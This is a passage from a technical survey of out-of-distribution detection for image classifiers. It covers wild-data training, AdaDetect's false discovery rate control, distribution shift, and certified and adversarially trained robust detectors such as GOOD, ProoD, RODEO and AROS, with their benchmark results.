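On CIFAR-100, the Taylor loss helps even when the collection contains no known images, so the gain there can't come entirely from resistance to them. The best number of terms depends on π, the number of classes and the test outliers. In one CIFAR-10 test, the best number was 20 with π = 0.1 and 30 with π = 0.5. For CIFAR-100, the best number was 300, the largest that Fukuda and Aizawa tried.

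Later methods try to separate the known images from the outliers in the unlabelled data. Earlier filters clustered labelled and unlabelled images together and, if one known class dominated a cluster, gave its label to every unlabelled image there. Poor features early in training led to wrong labels, which made the features worse. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead sorts images by energy, using quantiles of the labelled images' scores as thresholds. It adds images that look clearly known to the labelled data under their predicted class, uses those that look clearly unfamiliar as outliers, and leaves the rest out of training. An image that the model confidently misclassifies would still join the labelled data under the wrong class.

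Images of known classes from the outlier source can also be useful if the filter finds them. Training on a correctly labelled cat from the web collection teaches the network that an image isn't an outlier just because it looks like a web image, which discourages the source shortcut described earlier.

In *HOpenCls*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) work with hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. They also found that known inputs in wild data influenced training too much. Their method weakens the gradients of all wild inputs, then restores those of likely outliers, without estimating π. It also trains a separate detector for each known class and accepts an input if any detector does. If nine equally common known classes make up 90% of the wild data, 90% of a single detector's negative examples are wrongly labelled, compared with 10% for each class's own detector.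 On one difficult dataset, they report an 8.2% gain in overall accuracy over the strongest alternative.

### Limiting false discoveries

When outliers are rare, a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of known inputs among those flagged. Their method, AdaDetect, works on a batch of unlabelled inputs:

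1. Split the known inputs into a training group and a calibration group.
2. Mix the calibration group with the batch, and train a classifier to separate the training group from this mixture.
3. Score every input in the mixture by how likely it is to belong there.
4. Give each batch input a p-value: one plus the number of calibration inputs that score higher, divided by one plus the size of the calibration group.
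5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For a limit α and a batch of m inputs, find the largest j for which at least j p-values are at most αj/m, and flag the inputs with those p-values.

Suppose the batch and the calibration group each contain 1,000 inputs and α is 0.1. AdaDetect can flag 100 inputs only if each has a p-value of at most 0.01, which means that at most nine calibration inputs score higher than it does. If 900 of the batch inputs are known, about eight or nine of them should score this high, so roughly 9% of the flagged inputs would be known.

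The false discovery rate is guaranteed to be at most α times the share of known inputs in the batch. This holds for any classifier, because training does not reveal which inputs in the mixture come from the calibration group, though a poor classifier finds fewer outliers. The limit applies to the average over many batches, so the share of false discoveries in a single batch can be higher.

AdaDetect requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping known inputs in the batch with those in the reference sample would not change their joint distribution. Independent inputs from the same distribution meet this condition, as do some dependent ones. The calibration group must also be large enough to produce small p-values. To flag only one input in a batch of 1,000 at α = 0.1, its p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. A much smaller group is enough if many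 outliers are likely, and Marandon and colleagues generally recommend one as large as the batch.

### When the known inputs have changed

All the guarantees based on wild data assume that the known inputs in that data still follow the labelled distribution. Many experiments ensure this by design. Katz-Samuels and colleagues split one dataset to make their labelled and wild data, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested WOODS on held-out plant images mixed with ImageNet-O.

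Even a change in how common the known classes are can mislead the detector. Suppose cats and dogs were equally common in the labelled data, but 80% of the known inputs in the wild data are dogs. With π = 0.1, the ratio of wild to labelled density is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 for an ordinary dog. For a cat-like input whose outlier density is 5 times its labelled density, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.86. The detector therefore ranks the dog as the more likely outlier. AdaDetect would have the same problem, because the extra dogs break exchangeability and can fill its list of discoveries.

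Covariate shift has a similar effect. If all the labelled photographs of dogs were taken in sunshine, photographs of dogs in fog appear only in the wild data. WOODS would learn to reject them along with the outliers, since its objective rewards rejecting any wild input that the model can distinguish from labelled ones.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) treats unlabelled data collected in use as a mixture of ordinary known inputs, known classes with a changed appearance (such as dogs in fog), and new classes. Its method, SCONE, trains a detector to reject only the new classes and also improves the classifier's accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance. It keeps a margin between the labelled data and the detector's boundary, which leaves room for these changed inputs on the accepted side. This assumes that they stay closer to the labelled data than new classes do.

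The bell-curve example shows how adding a margin makes the detector miss more outliers. Suppose the known inputs have moved from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1). The old threshold of 1.645 now rejects 26% of them, and moving it out to 2.5 reduces this to 7%. But the detector then misses 7% of outliers from N(4, 1), up from 1%, and 69% of the nearer outliers from N(2, 1), up from 36%.

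## Do these methods hold up when an adversary chooses the inputs?

The methods so far assume that test outliers come from a distribution that does not depend on the detector. An adversary breaks this assumption by looking for outliers that the detector accepts. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of outliers, which would be an excellent benchmark result. Someone who can submit outliers and see the results needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that is accepted, and can then reuse it. Average performance on a fixed set of outliers is therefore little evidence of safety against an adversary.

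### Measuring the worst case

Most research studies a limited adversary, who starts from a given outlier and may change each pixel by at most ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels, and the picture looks the same to a person. The worst-case score of an outlier x is the highest score the adversary can reach:

s_max(x) = max s(x′), over all images x′ whose pixels are all within ε of those of x.

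The worst-case AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than s_max(x) for a random outlier x.

Such small changes matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by 3.07. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.06.

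Finding the exact maximum of a neural network's score over the allowed changes takes too much computation, so researchers bound it from both sides. An attack searches for a change that raises the score, usually by following the score's gradient. It may miss the worst change, so the AUROC measured under attack can be higher than the worst-case AUROC. A certificate proves that no allowed change can raise the score above some value, which gives a guaranteed AUROC that may be lower than the worst case.

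Outlier exposure offers almost no protection against adversarial inputs. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested how well a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure detected CIFAR-100 images. Its AUROC was 0.924 on unaltered images and 0.110 under an attack with ε = 0.01. They also warn that a network trained to be uncertain about outliers can have constant output around them. The gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based attack can't make progress and a weak detector looks robust.

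### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a certificate by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. Replace each pixel value with the interval from ε below it to ε above it.
2. For the upper end of a weighted sum, use the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. For the lower end, do the reverse.
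3. Apply ReLU to both ends.
4. Repeat for every layer. The upper end of the final interval is a limit that no allowed change can exceed.

In a small example, a discriminator receives two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an adversary can change each by up to ε = 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and another computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If the logit for "in-distribution" is the first unit minus the second, it is at most 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the in-distribution probability is at most 0.60.

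The true maximum of the logit is 0.2. The bound is too high because it uses x₁ = 0.6 in the first unit and x₁ = 0.4 in the second, which cannot both hold. Such errors build up in deep networks, but including the bound in the training loss can reduce them.

### GOOD: certifying the classifier

GOOD, the method from the 2020 paper, trains a classifier to keep its confidence low everywhere within ε of each auxiliary outlier. It computes an upper bound on the difference between every pair of logits in that region and takes the largest bound, a. The outlier loss is log(a²/2 + 1), which is zero only if all logits are equal throughout the region. The loss uses a logarithm because early in training a can be orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss.

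The auxiliary outliers came from Tiny Images, which also contains pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. Requiring guaranteed low confidence around those pictures also lowers the network's confidence on known images. GOOD-80 therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify, and the ordinary loss to the rest. GOOD-100 applies the worst-case loss to all the outliers.

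| Known data | Outliers | ε | Method | Ordinary AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Outlier exposure | 1.000 | 0.625 | none |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD-100 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD-80 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
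| Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.3 | GOOD-100 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers, which are easy to tell from photographs, but almost useless for letters, even though GOOD-100 separates unaltered letters from digits very well. In the letters test, the adversary could change pixels by 0.3, and some letters, such as "l", already look like digits.

Both GOOD versions classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as ordinary training of the same network. Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast this with the 71.2% reached by a classifier certified to keep its label under small changes to known images. But GOOD needs a fairly shallow network because the bounds are loose for deep ones, and ordinary deeper classifiers reach about 95%.

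### ProoD: certifying only a discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this drawback by leaving the classifier uncertified. Their method, ProoD, trains a small binary discriminator with interval bounds around the outliers and combines its output with that of a standard deep classifier. The combined prediction mixes the classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the classes, giving the classifier a weight of p(in|x), the probability that the input is in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived this formula as the optimum of outlier exposure.

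Even if an attack pushes the classifier's probability for some class to 1, the combined probability cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × p(in|x). If the certificate limits p(in|x) to 0.3 and there are ten classes, no allowed change can raise the top probability above 0.37. Computing this limit requires one bound per outlier, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes.

The discriminator trains on known inputs and worst-case outliers with equal weight, which makes it reject too often. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to its logit, which is equivalent to assuming that outliers are rarer than they were in training. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by about 20. They then keep the discriminator fixed and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output. A larger constant preserves ordinary detection but weakens the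 guarantee.

ProoD also stops ReLU networks from growing more confident far from their training data. The discriminator's last hidden layer uses ReLU, so its features cannot be negative, and any feature that keeps changing along a ray must eventually grow. All the weights from these features to the logit are negative. If at least one feature keeps growing, the logit therefore falls without limit, p(in|x) approaches zero, and every class probability approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held in every case they checked.

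The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers and ε = 0.01. ACET and ATOM are earlier defences that train on altered outliers but provide no certificate. ATOM also uses outlier mining.

| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | none |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | none |
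| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | none |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | none |
| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy and ordinary detection performance of outlier exposure and adds a guarantee on its worst-case AUROC, which lies between 0.533 and 0.541. GOOD-80 did better under attack, but its worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 0.434 to 0.768. ACET's AUROC under attack was below 0.05, although the method had looked robust in the 2020 experiments. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET on different outliers, used more varied attacks, and found that training ACET and ATOM sometimes produced almost no robustness.

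ProoD had an ordinary AUROC of 0.969 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.575 when the known classes were nine groups of ImageNet animals and the outliers were flowers. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as outliers, the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.197. No method at the time, including ProoD, gave a useful bound on FPR95, so a user who set the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs had no meaningful guarantee on the share of outliers that would also be accepted.

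### What a certificate leaves uncovered

These certificates cover changes of at most ε to each pixel of a given outlier. They do not cover larger changes, other kinds of change such as rotating the picture, or attacks that make the detector reject known inputs. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out this last kind of attack because robustness around known inputs usually lowers accuracy.

A certificate also doesn't help when the detector accepts an unaltered outlier. ProoD's CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 0.766 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it must therefore accept at least 19% of those outliers. (Each rejected outlier scores below at least 95% of known images, so rejecting more than 81% of outliers would make the AUROC higher than 0.766.) An adversary could look for outliers that the detector accepts.

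An adversary who can add or relabel auxiliary outliers in the training data can also influence what the detector learns to accept.

### Adversarial training on generated outliers

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each training input and trains the network on the altered version. It gives no certificate, but it works with deeper networks and can protect known inputs as well as outliers. It still needs suitable outliers to alter. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, a method first presented in 2024, generate them from the known images:

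1. Find words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a known image, then let a diffusion model remove it while steering the picture towards one of these descriptions.
3. Discard pictures that still match the original class name too well.
4. Train a classifier with a reject class on the known and generated images, altering both during training. The logit of the reject class is the outlier score.

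The experiments compared sources of training outliers, treating one class at a time as known. Each table cell gives the ordinary AUROC, then the AUROC under an attack on both known inputs and outliers.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CT scans of heads | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.644 / 0.152 | 0.590 / 0.005 | 0.548 / 0.071 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 / 0.693 | 0.618 / 0.013 | 0.766 / 0.365 |
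| Generated by RODEO | 0.874 / 0.702 | 0.873 / 0.686 | 0.851 / 0.656 |

Generation made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where ImageNet photographs already resemble the known images, but it made a very large difference on CT scans, which ImageNet photographs don't resemble.

Mirzaei and colleagues support their preference for near outliers with a theorem about two Gaussians, but the theorem concerns a badly placed threshold, and the gains in the table are in ranking. Suppose known inputs follow N(0, 1), test outliers follow N(3, 1) and an adversary can move any input by 0.5. Training on outliers from N(3, 1) puts the threshold at 1.5 and gives an error rate of 15.9%. Training on outliers from N(5, 1) moves the threshold to 2.5 and raises the error rate to 26.1%. Both detectors rank inputs in the same order, so their AUROC is identical.

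### Stability instead of more outliers

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) proposes AROS, which needs no outlier images. AROS adversarially trains a classifier on known images, then generates virtual outliers from their features, much as VOS does. The features then pass through a neural differential equation, a layer that moves a point z over time according to dz/dt = h(z). Training encourages each feature vector to lie near a resting point z*, where h(z*) = 0, and nearby points to return to it. For example, if h(z) = −2(z − z*), a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.014 after one unit of time. A final layer separates known inputs from outliers.

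The table shows their comparison, with ordinary AUROC followed by AUROC under attack. The attack changed both known images and outliers by up to 8/255, about three times the limit in the ProoD tests. ATD is an earlier method that trains adversarially on a fixed outlier collection.

| Method | CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 0.879 / 0.000 | 0.754 / 0.002 |
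| ATD | 0.820 / 0.371 | 0.575 / 0.121 |
| RODEO | 0.756 / 0.378 | 0.615 / 0.290 |
| AROS | 0.882 / 0.801 | 0.743 / 0.670 |

RODEO's own CIFAR-10 scores were much higher, 0.932 on ordinary inputs and 0.695 on attacked ones, because they are averages over many outlier sets, most of them far from CIFAR-10. On LSUN scenes, RODEO still scored slightly higher than AROS under attack (0.851 against 0.824).

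The stability terms account for most of AROS's robustness. Removing them lowered its AUROC under attack on CIFAR-100 images from 0.801 to 0.176, while adding real auxiliary outliers to the full method raised it only to 0.816. Two other standard attacks lowered AROS's AUROC to 0.789 and 0.764. AROS does not certify individual inputs, because its stability theorems apply close to a resting point that meets certain conditions, and training encourages those conditions without checking them for each new image.

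### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer results look better but come from weaker tests. Li, Chang and Chen (2025) also train adversarially without auxiliary outliers in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, SaGD, had an average AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10 across unaltered images and five attacks, but the attacks ran for only ten steps, compared with 1,000 in the AROS tests. In the SaGD tests, ATOM still had an AUROC of 0.726 under a standard gradient attack. Mirzaei and Mathis ran the longer version of that attack with the same perturbation limit of 8/255 and measured less than 0.06 for ATOM on every CIFAR-10 outlier set. The trained models and some of the outlier sets differed, but the large gap suggests that the short attacks missed much of the damage an adversary could do.

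A modest gain in robustness may not require retraining. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of each input and takes the median. If the median is above a threshold, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely. On CIFAR-10, under attacks that changed inputs by up to 8/255, ROSS raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.038 to 0.527 when the attack raised outliers' scores, and from 0.279 to 0.523 when it lowered known images' scores. With the best underlying score, ROSS reached about 0.59 against both attacks. These figures may be too optimistic, because the main tests aimed the attack at the underlying score, and an adversary who knows about ROSS would aim at the combined score.

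### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. In Meinke and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, accuracy was 77.4% with ordinary training, 73.0% with ACET and 68.3% with ATOM. It was 77.2% with ProoD, which leaves the classifier out of the certified training.

Methods designed to resist attacks can also perform worse on unaltered inputs. AROS matched the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its AUROC for unaltered photographs of plants and animals was 0.846, compared with 0.979 for the best non-robust method in the same comparison. On unaltered factory defects, RODEO had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.996 for a specialised detector without adversarial training. Under attack, RODEO's AUROC was only 0.149.

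Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar pattern in 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture. Most of those with accuracy below the baseline's 76.2% had been adversarially trained. Within this group, lower accuracy tended to go with worse outlier detection, averaged over 21 detectors. The link was steep for confidence-based scores and weaker for scores based on distances between features. None of the classifiers had been trained for outlier detection, so the study measures the effect of adversarial training on the underlying classifier, before any method adds outliers to compensate.
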